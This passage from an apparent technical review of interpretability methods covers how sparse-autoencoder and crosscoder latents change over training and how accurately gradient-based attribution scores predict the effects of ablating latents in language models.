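The sparsity penalty grows with the length of the decoder vector d_{i,k}, so training shrinks this vector at checkpoints where the latent does not help the reconstruction. Ge and colleagues therefore use its length to measure how strongly a latent is present at each checkpoint. As a check, they trained linear classifiers to predict from a checkpoint's activations whether a latent was active. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of −0.867 with this length.

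Some latents were present from random initialisation and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. In the larger model, latents that respond to the previous token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Most latents involved in induction (copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token) appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

A crosscoder changes where a latent's movement enters the chain rule. All the checkpoints share a_i, so the term with da_i/dt is zero, and latent i affects the change in loss through its decoder direction instead. For a small change in that direction, its share is

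a_i ∇L(x_k) · (change in d_{i,k})

(In practice, a threshold in Ge and colleagues' crosscoder can also switch a latent off at checkpoints where its decoder vector is short.)

Ge and colleagues computed activation times gradient separately at each checkpoint rather than attributing changes in this way. They used a task metric in place of the loss, and integrated gradients with ten steps. If a latent's score rises from one checkpoint to the next, its decoder vector may have grown or changed direction, or the later layers may have become more sensitive to it.

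For subject–verb agreement, the metric was the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms. For indirect object identification, it was the difference between the logits of two names. In this task, one of two people named in a sentence gives something away, and the model has to complete the sentence with the other's name. For induction, the metric was the log-probability of the correct token in sequences of random tokens with a repeated pattern. This log-probability is the negative of the prediction loss on that token, but such sequences are very different from ordinary training text.

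In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", latents for plural nouns became important earlier in training than latents that mark the end of the phrase between subject and verb. Removing a few tens of the top latents disrupted performance on the tasks. Keeping only the top latents was usually enough to recover performance, but not for indirect object identification, which Ge and colleagues suggest needs many interacting latents.

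In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. Their metric for subject–verb agreement was the log-probability of the wrong verb form minus that of the correct one. They used integrated gradients to estimate how setting each latent to zero would affect the metric at each checkpoint. They then divided the latent's absolute effect at each checkpoint by the sum of its absolute effects at all the checkpoints compared.

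Bayazit and colleagues compared Pythia checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. A latent for the word fragment "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, while one for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. They read this as a shift from specific tokens towards grammatical categories. The model's accuracy on agreement had passed 90% by 4 billion tokens and remained stable until 286 billion. The attributions thus changed considerably while performance barely changed, so a latent's score can change without the model improving.

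The shares also don't show the size or direction of the effects. A latent with effects of +0.3 and −0.3 at two checkpoints gets shares of 0.5 and 0.5, the same as if it had helped equally at both. Bayazit and colleagues caution that gradient attribution does not guarantee a causal relationship.

The matching can also fail. Ge and colleagues found three latents that all responded to long passages with repeated text, each present during a different stretch of training. Larger crosscoders split this concept into more latents. When one latent's score drops and another's rises, the same concept may have moved from one latent to the other.

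### Concept Energy

Wang and colleagues start from concepts chosen in advance instead of latents. At each checkpoint, they train a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression, to read a concept such as part of speech from the model's activations. The probe's weights define a subspace U with k dimensions. If g is the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activation, the share of squared gradient in the subspace is

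π = Σ ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ ‖g‖²

with both sums over many token positions. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space would capture k/d on average, so they take log₂ of π divided by k/d. In Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, 15 random directions would capture about 1.5% of the squared gradient. A part-of-speech subspace that captured 6% would score about 2.

A probe can also succeed by memorising a label for each word. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues train a control probe on random labels, one per word type, and subtract its score to get Concept Energy. They also subtract the control probe's accuracy (or R²) from decodability, which measures how well a probe can read the concept.

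They measured Concept Energy and decodability for 12 concepts, from word frequencies to named entities, at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Concept Energy reached its first peak before decodability rose most steeply for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 in Pythia-1B. The two events coincided for one concept in Pythia-410M and two in Pythia-1B. Only part of speech in Pythia-1B showed the reverse order.

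This ordering depends on which events are compared. About 45% of the Concept Energy curves for individual layers have more than one peak. Wang and colleagues compare the first peak with the steepest rise in decodability over all of training, which favours an early date for Concept Energy. With the highest peak instead, Concept Energy comes earlier for 8 concepts in one model and 7 in the other. With the point where the curve has accumulated half of its positive area, it comes earlier for only 4 concepts in each model and later for 3.

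Concept Energy uses gradients without activations, so it can be high along directions where the model's activations are close to zero. It also leaves out the movement that the chain rule requires, so a large squared gradient shows that changes within the subspace would affect the loss, but not whether any took place or whether they lowered it. Because π is a share, it can rise even while the gradients in the subspace shrink, if the others shrink faster. Wang and colleagues warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept.

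## How well the score predicts the effect of removing a latent

Tests on SAE latents suggest that activation times gradient usually ranks them in roughly the order of their ablation effects, but the estimate for any one latent can be badly wrong. Underestimates are the most troublesome errors, because a latent with a score near zero can have a large effect that nobody checks.

### Saturation

Suppose that one latent supplies a margin of 10 in favour of the correct token, and nothing else affects the prediction. The model gives that token a probability p of 0.99995, and the loss is 0.000045 nats. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin, −(1 − p), is −0.000045, so the latent's score is −0.00045. Removing the latent takes the margin to zero and raises the loss by 0.693 nats, about 1,500 times the increase estimated from the score.

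The estimate for latent 1 in the running example was too small for the same reason, but the error grows quickly with the model's confidence. Here the loss stays almost flat until the margin has fallen most of the way, and 82% of the rise comes below a margin of 2. Adding the second-order term only raises the estimate to 0.0027, because the curvature at a margin of 10 is also close to zero.

Rankings that combine scores from different tokens therefore favour latents that are active where the model is uncertain. Latent 2 in the running example has a score 200 times as large as the saturated latent's, yet removing latent 2 changes the loss by only 0.074.

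Attributing the margin instead of the loss avoids this problem. The slope is then 1 everywhere, so the latent scores 10, exactly how far the margin falls when we remove it. Kramár and colleagues point out that a logit difference may favour first-order estimates because it is linear in the final logits. But the difference depends on which wrong token we compare with the right one, and that choice can be arbitrary if several continuations are plausible.

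### Redundancy

Suppose two latents each supply a margin of 10, for a total of 20. Removing either one leaves a margin of 10 and raises the loss by 0.000045 nats, while removing both raises it by 0.693 nats.

The scores and the effects of the single ablations are all almost exactly zero, so a test that compares them would count both scores as accurate, even though the prediction depends entirely on the pair. Shapley values, or integrated gradients with both latents moving together, would give each latent half of the 0.693. Attributing the margin would also reveal both latents, giving each a score of 10.

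### Attention, activation cutoffs and compensation

Attention softmaxes can saturate too, like the final softmax. Each attention head uses a softmax to divide a total weight of 1 among token positions, based on how well the current position's query vector matches each position's key vector. Suppose there are two positions, and the first one's match is 8 higher than the second's only because of one latent. The first position then has a weight of 0.9997. The first-order estimate predicts that removing the latent would lower this weight by 0.003, but it actually falls to 0.5.

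Attention can saturate even when the model is unsure of the next token, and attributing a logit difference does not prevent this saturation. Kramár and colleagues ran Pythia-12B on a prompt about a city and its country, and ranked its queries and keys by both estimated and actual effect. Many of the queries and keys that the estimate ranked much too low could change an attention weight considerably.

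Cutoffs in activation functions can make the estimate too small or too large. If a ReLU neuron in a later layer has an input of −0.5, of which the latent contributes −2, the neuron is off and its gradient is zero. The estimated effect through this neuron is therefore zero, but removing the latent raises the input to 1.5 and switches the neuron on. If instead the input is 0.5 and the latent contributes +2, the estimate is that the neuron's output falls by 2, but it can only fall by 0.5.

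Later layers can also compensate for a removal. Part of a latent's effect reaches the output directly through the residual stream, and part goes through later layers, which may change the loss in the opposite direction. When the two parts nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose removing a latent would raise the loss by 1.00 nats through the direct path and lower it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total rise of 0.05. If the estimate of the direct effect is exact but the estimate of the indirect effect is 5% too large, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.9975 = 0.0025, a twentieth of the true rise.

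Kramár and colleagues found signs of this cancellation among neurons in Pythia-12B. They divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect, so a ratio well above 1 means the indirect effects cancel much of the direct one. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with a direct effect. Of the three neurons with the worst underestimates, two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

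### Estimates compared with measured effects

Olmo and colleagues also used their random perturbations to test the first-order estimate in GPT-2. The absolute value of a perturbation's dot product with the gradient generally correlated better with the change in loss than the perturbation's length did, especially in later layers and for smaller perturbations. This is evidence that the gradient contains information about the change in loss that length does not, but the result may not apply to latents, which do not point in random directions. In a separate test, they found that from layer 3 onwards the loss is more sensitive to perturbations along the difference between two real activation vectors than along a random direction.

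Picozzi tested actual removals, setting SAE latents in Pythia-410M to zero one at a time. The 303 ablations covered 57 latents of a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. The rank correlations depend on what the estimate is supposed to predict:

| Estimate | Target | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher estimate | KL divergence caused by the ablation | 0.997 |
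| Activation alone | KL divergence caused by the ablation | 0.896 |
| Size of the attribution-patching estimate | Absolute value of the signed effect on the chosen objective | 0.987 |
| Attribution patching | Fraction of the probability change on a selected token | 0.506 |
| Squared first-order effect divided by Fisher estimate | Fraction of the probability change on a selected token | 0.935 |

Removing a latent that shifts probability from one wrong token to another causes a KL divergence but doesn't change the loss on the right token. The Fisher estimate's 0.997 therefore isn't evidence that it predicts a change in loss better than attribution patching does. Attribution patching's 0.987 is more relevant to the loss contribution, because attribution patching with a zero baseline is the same product of activation and gradient with its sign reversed.

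A rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size. If every estimate were half the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. The 303 ablations are not independent tests, because they come from 57 latents of one SAE.

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.838 between mean absolute activation times gradient and exact patching for SAE latents, rising above 0.95 within the top 5%. However, it is unclear what these correlations measure. The paper defines the metric as the KL divergence between the normal and patched outputs, which has zero gradient at the normal activations, so scores computed exactly as written would all be zero.

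Accuracy also varies with depth. Marks and colleagues plotted estimated against exact effects for SAE latents and reconstruction errors at every layer of Pythia-70M, using 30 sentences where a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. The estimates were generally good, but too small in the first layer's MLP and in the early residual stream, where a change passes through more nonlinear layers before it reaches the output. Their metric was the difference between the log-probabilities of two verb forms. This equals the difference between their logits, so saturation in the final softmax doesn't affect it. Saturation can affect the loss, which would probably be harder to predict for that reason.

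First-order estimates do much worse when the ablated component is large. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) mean-ablated whole components of a two-layer transformer trained on nested brackets. Across five training runs, the correlation between estimated and measured effects ranged from −0.632 to +0.585, and was negative in three. In Pythia-70M, estimates for whole layers were 10 to 100 times too small.

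Averaging may explain part of that shortfall, because signed first-order estimates tend to cancel over many tokens and the effects of real ablations do not. The score could predict those effects much better on individual tokens than on average.

### Cutoffs between one SAE and the next

Researchers also use gradients to predict how removing a latent changes the latents of an SAE at the next layer. If that SAE uses TopK, a small change can push one latent out of the top k and bring in another. The first-order prediction keeps the original top k fixed, so it misses this swap.

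Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured this using public SAEs that keep 16 of 32,768 latents at each position, at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. Zeroing one latent at layer 3 changed which latents the layer 4 SAE kept in 84% of cases. Li's correction uses the same derivatives to predict the value of every layer 4 latent before selection, including those that weren't kept, and then picks the top 16 again. This lowered the median error in the predicted change from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is exact and 1 is the error from predicting no change.

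The problem mostly affects TopK SAEs. In ReLU SAEs, when a latent becomes active, its activation starts at zero and grows from there, so missing it matters less. The median error for a ReLU pair was 0.075 without the correction and 0.022 with it.

Li then put the predicted layer 4 latents back into the model and measured the effect on subject–verb agreement. The new selection gave more accurate predictions of the latents but less accurate predictions of the output. Over 4,893 interventions, the mean error in the predicted logit difference was 0.285 with the new selection and 0.146 with the original. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237.

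The reconstruction error explains this result. When one latent replaces another, the reconstruction jumps but the model's activation changes much less, so the error must change in the opposite direction. Li's test kept the error at its old value, so nothing offset the jump.

These experiments measure the effect of latents on other latents and, in the last test, on a logit difference, but not how well c_i predicts the loss. When we compute c_i, the original model runs from the SAE's layer onwards, so no later SAE applies a TopK cutoff. These cutoffs matter when a researcher draws a graph from latents to later latents, or when SAE reconstructions replace the model's activations.

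### Integrated gradients and second-order corrections

Integrated gradients correct the error caused by saturation by averaging the slope between the baseline and the actual activation. For the latent that supplies a margin of 10, averaging the slopes at the midpoints of ten equal steps gives an estimate of 0.683, close to the true effect of 0.693. The formula that Marks and colleagues use includes the slope at the baseline but not at the actual activation, and it gives 0.964 with ten steps.

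Marks and colleagues found that integrated gradients improved the estimates considerably in the early layers, where the plain gradient was worst. Latents at the same place in the model can share passes, but latents at different depths need separate ones, so the compute required grows with both the number of integration steps and the number of depths.

When latents share the same passes, they all move together, so each latent's score is a portion of their joint effect, as with the two redundant latents. Integrated gradients estimate the effect of removing one latent only if that latent moves while the others stay fixed, which requires a separate path for each latent.

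*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares such separate paths with a second-order correction, which uses a Hessian-vector product to find how the gradient changes along one direction without computing the whole Hessian. The correction can also divide the change in activation into several steps and apply the second-order formula at each. In the running example, five steps raise the second-order estimate for removing latent 1 from 0.663 to 0.770, close to the true 0.773.

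They tested attention heads rather than latents, in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, using the log-probability of the correct next token (minus the loss). Their error measure takes the five heads with the largest true effects and divides the mean error by the range of true effects. A selection of the results, in percent:

| Model and task | First order | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
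|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling a fact | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |

The one-step correction lowered the error by 4% to 92% in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. The paper's text claims a reduction of 72–90% for attention heads, but most of these results are below 72%. In the exception, Pythia-410M choosing a name, the change in activation was so large that the correction overshot and doubled the error.

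The remaining errors on factual recall are odd, because integrated gradients along a single head's path must converge to the exact effect as the number of steps grows. If the error is still 41% after ten steps, either the output changes too abruptly along the path for ten steps to capture, or the estimate and the exact measurement differ in some other way.

Both methods use ten backward passes per head in this comparison, because each step of the correction takes two. Computing one slope at the midpoint of each step takes only one backward pass per step, and its error shrinks at the same rate as the correction's as steps are added. To leading order, the midpoint error is a quarter of the correction's for the same number of steps. For latent 1, five midpoint slopes give 0.772.

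Neither method seems worth using for a single removal, since patching one head exactly normally requires less computation. Zhang and Wang propose to save effort by correcting only the heads with a high reliability score, but computing the score already requires computing the correction. The score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. In the running example it is 0.82 for latent 1 and 0.20 for latent 2, so their suggested threshold of 0.3 rightly flags latent 1.

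The ratio is a moderately informative warning sign. Among 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 40%, including 89% of those with an error above half the true effect. However, only 36% of the flagged estimates had an error that large.

### AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, makes two changes to attribution patching. To deal with saturated attention, it recomputes the attention weights exactly after replacing a query or key, and uses the gradient only from the weights onwards. In the example above, it would use the true fall in weight from 0.9997 to 0.5. Doing this for all the queries and keys in a model takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

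Extending it to SAE latents is harder, because a latent in the residual stream can affect the queries and keys of every head in the next layer at once. Li recomputed the attention weights for each removed latent. Combined with selecting again, this lowered the error in the predicted next-layer latents from 0.017 to 0.013 in SAEs that Li had trained.

AtP\*'s other change, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose the latent with a direct effect of 1.00 and an estimated indirect effect of −0.9975 is in layer 3 of a 12-layer model, and the whole indirect effect passes through layer 8. Blocking layer 8 gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking layer 3 gives zero, and blocking any other layer gives 0.0025. GradDrop multiplies the average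 by 12/11, which gives 0.093. This is nearly twice the true effect of 0.05, but large enough for a researcher to notice the latent. Taking absolute values loses the sign, so GradDrop can't show whether the latent helps or harms.

Kramár and colleagues tested both changes on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using the negative log-probability. They measured how many forward passes it took to find the components with the largest effects and confirm them by patching. Plain attribution patching did better than every alternative they tried except AtP\*, which found some important components that the plain estimate had ranked very low. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because a component's effects rarely cancel on every prompt.

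### Relevance rules

*RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, whose rules pass the output back through each layer while preserving its total. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes the method as attribution patching with a modified backward pass. The modification treats some quantities as constants during differentiation and doesn't change the model's predictions.

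For an activation function, the constant is the ratio of its output to its input. At an input of 1, GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, has an output of 0.841 and a slope of 1.083. If a latent supplies the whole input, removing it lowers the output by 0.841. Using the ratio predicts this change exactly, while using the slope overestimates it. For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are the same, so this rule doesn't help with a neuron that is switched off.

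Many models' MLPs also multiply two quantities computed from the same input. If these are 2 and 3, their product is 6. Quantity times gradient gives 6 for each, a total of 12, so RelP halves both gradients to make the shares add up to 6. This gives the correct estimate for a latent that supplies both quantities, since removing it lowers the product by 6. But removing a latent that supplies only one of them also lowers the product by 6, while RelP's estimate is 3.

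Related methods have had mixed results in tests. In experiments by Arora and colleagues, a relevance method called AttnLRP ranked model components much as exact interventions did. Rankings from weaker gradient methods differed from those from exact interventions mainly for MLPs. But Zhang and Wang found that GIM, which also modifies the backward pass, was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. GIM's developers designed it to find circuits (sets of connected components that carry out a task) rather than to predict individual effects.

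### Learned masks

Arora and colleagues' Matryoshka attribution trains a score for each component to rank the components by importance. The scores start at zero. At every training step, the method picks a random number k and converts the scores to mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to k. It runs the model with each component set to a mix of its actual and baseline values, weighted by its mask value, then adjusts the scores to improve the output. Because k varies, the scores have to work for both small and large sets of components.

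The gradient at the start of training is activation times gradient, measured from the baseline and evaluated with the mask in place. Further training can correct for interactions, including redundancy. When k is small, the mask weakens both redundant latents at once, which lowers the margin enough that the loss depends on each.

On a public benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, the method scored an average of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next-best method. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components, replaces the others with their values from a contrasting prompt, and measures how much of a logit difference remains, where 1 means the same difference as in the full model. The score of 5.6 therefore means that the partial models preferred the right answer much more strongly than the full model did. It does not mean that they reproduced the full model's behaviour more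 closely.

Arora and colleagues added a measure that counts correct preferences and gives more weight to small sets. They also included SAE latents from the MLPs of Llama-3.1-8B. Matryoshka attribution scored highest on the original measure for every type of component, but integrated gradients sometimes did slightly better on the new measure.

Training the learned scores took 5,000 steps per task on the extended benchmark, whereas plain scores take one backward pass per prompt. The learned scores apply to a whole dataset, and adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. They rank components by which to keep first, but don't estimate how much removing a latent changes the loss, in nats, on a particular token.

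### Ranking by score, then ablating

An estimate may be unnecessary for a few tokens. In the SAEs that Li studied, only 16 latents are active at a position, so measuring their effects exactly takes 16 forward passes. A text of 1,000 tokens with an SAE at each of six layers would take 96,000 passes. At that scale, the score is useful for choosing which ablations to run first.

Kramár and colleagues recommend patching components in order of the estimate's absolute value, largest first. They average the absolute values when there are several prompts. For latents, the ablation should use the same baseline as the score. The measured change in loss should then replace the estimate, since the score only serves to choose which latents to ablate.

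This procedure catches latents that rank too high, because their measured effects turn out to be small, but it misses latents that rank too low to be tested. These include latents behind very confident predictions, latents that keep a later neuron inactive or an attention head fixed on one position, and latents whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. A second ranking by logit difference can recover latents hidden by confidence in the final prediction, but not the others. Early-layer latents are also worth ablating more often than their scores suggest.

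To check whether AtP\* had missed components with large effects, Kramár and colleagues set aside the 1,024 components with the highest AtP\* estimates and patched random subsets of the rest. For each component, they compared the average effect of subsets that included it with that of subsets that did not. A statistical test then gave an upper bound on the effect of any component outside the top 1,024. The method assumes that effects are approximately additive.

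Removing random subsets of latents can also reveal redundant latents, which wrongly seem unimportant when removed one at a time. If each latent has a one in ten chance of being in a subset, a subset that contains one of the two redundant latents also contains the other a tenth of the time, and removing both raises the loss by 0.693 nats. For each of the two, the loss is therefore 0.069 nats higher on average when the subset includes it than when it doesn't, which is about 1,500 times the effect of removing that latent alone.

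## How the scores depend on the choice of latents

A latent's loss contribution depends on the vector it adds to the model's activation. Two dictionaries (sets of latents with their decoder directions) can split the same activation into different vectors, so the scores can change completely even when the language model, the text and the loss stay the same.

### Rescaling and regrouping

Doubling a latent's activation and halving its decoder vector leaves its score unchanged. Rotating the model's coordinates also leaves the score unchanged, because the gradient and the decoder vector rotate together.

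Regrouping the directions does change the scores. Take a model with two possible next tokens and an activation of x = (1, 1). The logit of the correct token minus the logit of the other is 2(x_1 − x_2), which is zero here, so the loss is 0.693 nats and its gradient is (−1, 1). Three dictionaries could divide x as follows:

| Vectors that add up to x | Loss contributions | Change in loss on removing each |
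|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | −1 and +1 | +1.434 and −0.566 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (51, −49) and (−50, 50) | −100 and +100 | +199.307 and −0.693 |

With one latent per axis, one latent helps the prediction and the other harms it, but a single latent along (1, 1) does neither. The last row contains two large vectors that nearly cancel, and their scores are a hundred times those in the first row. Exact ablation also depends on the dictionary, so the first-order approximation isn't the cause of this dependence.

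The total is zero in every row, because it doesn't depend on the dictionary. Likewise, if one latent replaces several and adds the same vector that they added together, its score is the sum of theirs. So a group of latents can have a stable total even when their individual scores are arbitrary.

There is only one way to write x as a combination of two given directions in a plane. A sparse autoencoder has far more latents than dimensions, so there are infinitely many ways to write x as a combination of its decoder directions, and the encoder determines which one is used. The encoder is trained to produce combinations with few active latents, but those latents are not necessarily the units that the later layers use.

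### Splitting and absorption

As SAEs get larger, a latent often splits into several more specific ones. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that a large enough dictionary could give every data point its own latent.

Suppose a latent for French text splits into ten latents with the same decoder direction, each active on a different tenth of the French tokens. The score on each token stays the same, but each new latent's mean absolute score is a tenth of the original's. All ten would rank below an unsplit latent with a fifth of the original's mean absolute score. If two latents instead share each activation equally, each gets half the original's score on every token and a quarter of its mean squared score.

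Absorption makes a general latent inactive on some tokens where its concept is present, because a more specific latent supplies the same information. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, summarises the earlier finding that the sparsity objective causes this when concepts form a hierarchy, and that changing the SAE's size or sparsity does not resolve it. Suppose that on the word "snake" a latent for words beginning with S scores −0.3 and a latent for snakes scores −0.1. If the snake latent's decoder direction also includes the first letter, the SAE can leave the S latent off. The scores then become 0 and −0.4, so the first letter seems to play no part in the prediction.

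A latent can also point in the right direction and still never respond to its concept. Bal tested this in a toy model with known features, counting a feature as matched if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. The matching latent was never active when the feature was present for 2 of the 22 matched features in a well-trained SAE, and for 17 of 22 in a degraded one. In some of these cases, two features have opposite directions, so one latent matches both, but the encoder activates it for only one of them. The latent scores zero whenever the other feature is present, even though changing the model's activation along its direction would change the output.

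### Training seeds and massive activations

Training an SAE again from different random weights also produces different latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which two SAEs for Llama-3-8B shared only 30% of their latents. It also cites Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the subspaces spanned by the latents mostly recur even when individual latents do not.

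Delisle and Tan found that in many models, the latents with the largest effects on the loss were less reproducible across seeds than latents overall. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on ten models and ranked the latents by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero in the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if the SAE from another seed had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. In five models, the SAEs shared 47–63% of all their latents but only 5–11% of the top 50.

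They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. In those five models, massive activations put 93% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large their activations are. One latent along PC1 can therefore reconstruct this component exactly, but so can several latents tilted away from PC1 if their parts in other directions cancel, like the two large vectors in the table above. Each training run finds a different set of tilted latents, which Delisle and Tan call tiles.

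Tiles make up about 1% of the latents in use, but their share of the total ablation effect is up to 66 times as large. Delisle and Tan also tested removing only the part of each top-ranked latent's vector outside PC1, which reproduced 88–100% of the average rise in loss from removing the whole latent in the four models they tested. Much of the measured importance therefore seems to come from disturbing a cancellation that the SAE introduced.

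The same cancelling parts enter the loss contribution. Each can have a large dot product with the gradient, even though their sum is close to zero. A ranking by absolute score could therefore also put tiles near the top, depending on the gradient's direction.

To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the PC1 component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This raised the share of the top 50 latents that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. For an existing SAE, they suggest excluding latents even slightly aligned with PC1 from the ranking, which gave a share of 77.5–96%. The problem also affects crosscoders, and therefore the matching of latents across checkpoints. In four crosscoders for Pythia-1.4B, removing PC1 from both inputs raised the share from 3–4% to 83–93%.

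The two Gemma 2 models did not have this problem, and 87% and 92% of their top latents recurred without any correction. The baseline also affects how often latents recur. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan replaced each latent's activations with other nonzero values from the same latent, only on tokens where it was active. The top 50 latents recurred at a rate of 83%, without PC1 being removed. In Pythia-1.4B, the same procedure gave only 27.5%.

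### What the reconstruction error contains

PC1 can also hide a large reconstruction error. If it holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share outside PC1 ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

In GPT-2, PC1 holds 97% of the variance. Delisle and Tan's SAE left 14% of the remaining variance unexplained, which is only 0.4% of the total. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Among public SAEs, the unexplained share of variance outside PC1 is close to the unexplained share of total variance for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. For Qwen Scope, it is typically about 99 times as large, unless the most extreme activations are left out.

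Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs, so massive activations probably had little effect on their measurements. They fitted a linear map B to predict the error ε from the original activation x. It explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. This splits the error's score into two parts:

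∇L(x) · ε = ∇L(x) · Bx + ∇L(x) · (ε − Bx)

The linear part of the error, Bx, shrank as the SAEs got wider. The nonlinear part, ε − Bx, stayed a roughly constant share of the activation's variance in the middle layers when the number of active latents was kept about the same. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear part includes features the SAE has not yet learned, and that the nonlinear part mostly does not. If so, a wider SAE would move some of the error's score to new latents, but the nonlinear part's score would still not be assigned to any latent.

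Engels and colleagues tested this by training new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of one SAE's error. The new SAEs left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear part and 54% for the linear part, and the latents from the linear part scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are fairly small and come from a single original SAE.

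The nonlinear part still affects the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. Improving the encoding, by using a slower search to choose activations for the same decoder directions, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

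Earlier work had found that replacing GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions changed the output much more than random perturbations of the same length did. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) replaced the random directions with differences between two other real activations, which closed much of the gap, though the result varied by layer. The reconstruction errors therefore affect the output about as much as realistic changes of the same length, so we can't assume that ε will have a small score.

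### Gradient SAEs

Olmo and colleagues bring the prediction loss into the SAE by adding its gradient to the rule that chooses which latents are active. Let z_i be the value that the encoder computes for latent i before selection. Their Gradient SAE keeps the k latents with the largest values of

z_i + β z_i |∂L/∂a_i|

For a positive z_i, the second term is β times the absolute loss contribution that the latent would have if its activation were z_i. The selected latents keep the value z_i, and the SAE still trains on reconstruction error alone. But training updates only the selected latents, so the dictionary gradually shifts towards directions that affect the loss.

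Olmo and colleagues set β to 100,000. The derivatives along the decoder directions they sampled averaged only 0.00002 to 0.00003, so the gradient term is typically two or three times as large as the activation term. They report that performance degrades if β is too large, so the SAE needs both terms.

Olmo and colleagues trained the SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with 15,360 latents. Gradient SAEs reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK SAEs and added slightly less loss when their output replaced the original activations, particularly with more active latents. With 32 active latents, the share of dead latents (those inactive for five batches in a row) was 0.34 for Gradient SAEs and 0.43 for TopK SAEs. Olmo and colleagues write that Gradient SAEs have fewer dead latents than other architectures, but they report a lower share, 0.29, for end-to-end SAEs.

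The largest difference was in steering, which adds a latent's decoder direction to the model's activation to change the output. Olmo and colleagues identified the tokens that each direction most directly promotes and measured how much steering raised those tokens' probabilities. The average rise was more than five times as large for Gradient SAEs as for TopK SAEs, and other tokens gained less. The most effective latents were about equally effective in both, but Gradient SAEs had fewer latents with almost no effect. Human raters judged the two kinds of latents similarly interpretable.

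The selection rule depends on L, the loss on the actual next token, so the set of active latents can depend on a token the model has not yet seen. Two texts that are identical up to some position can have different active latents there if their next tokens differ. The proof that scores cancel under the model's own predictions requires the context to fix a_i, so it doesn't apply to Gradient SAE latents. A nonzero signed average for one of these latents therefore doesn't necessarily indicate miscalibration.

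### End-to-end SAEs

Braun and colleagues change the training objective instead. They replace the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and train the SAE to minimise the KL divergence between the resulting and original output distributions, plus a sparsity penalty. The language model's weights stay fixed. Because this objective does not use the actual next token, the context still determines each latent's activation.

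The reconstruction could produce the right output through a different computation in the later layers. To discourage this, a second version also penalises differences between the activations in those layers and their original values. Neither version requires the SAE to reconstruct the activation at its own layer.

For GPT-2 small at layer 6, Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs that raised the loss by similar amounts:

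| SAE | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

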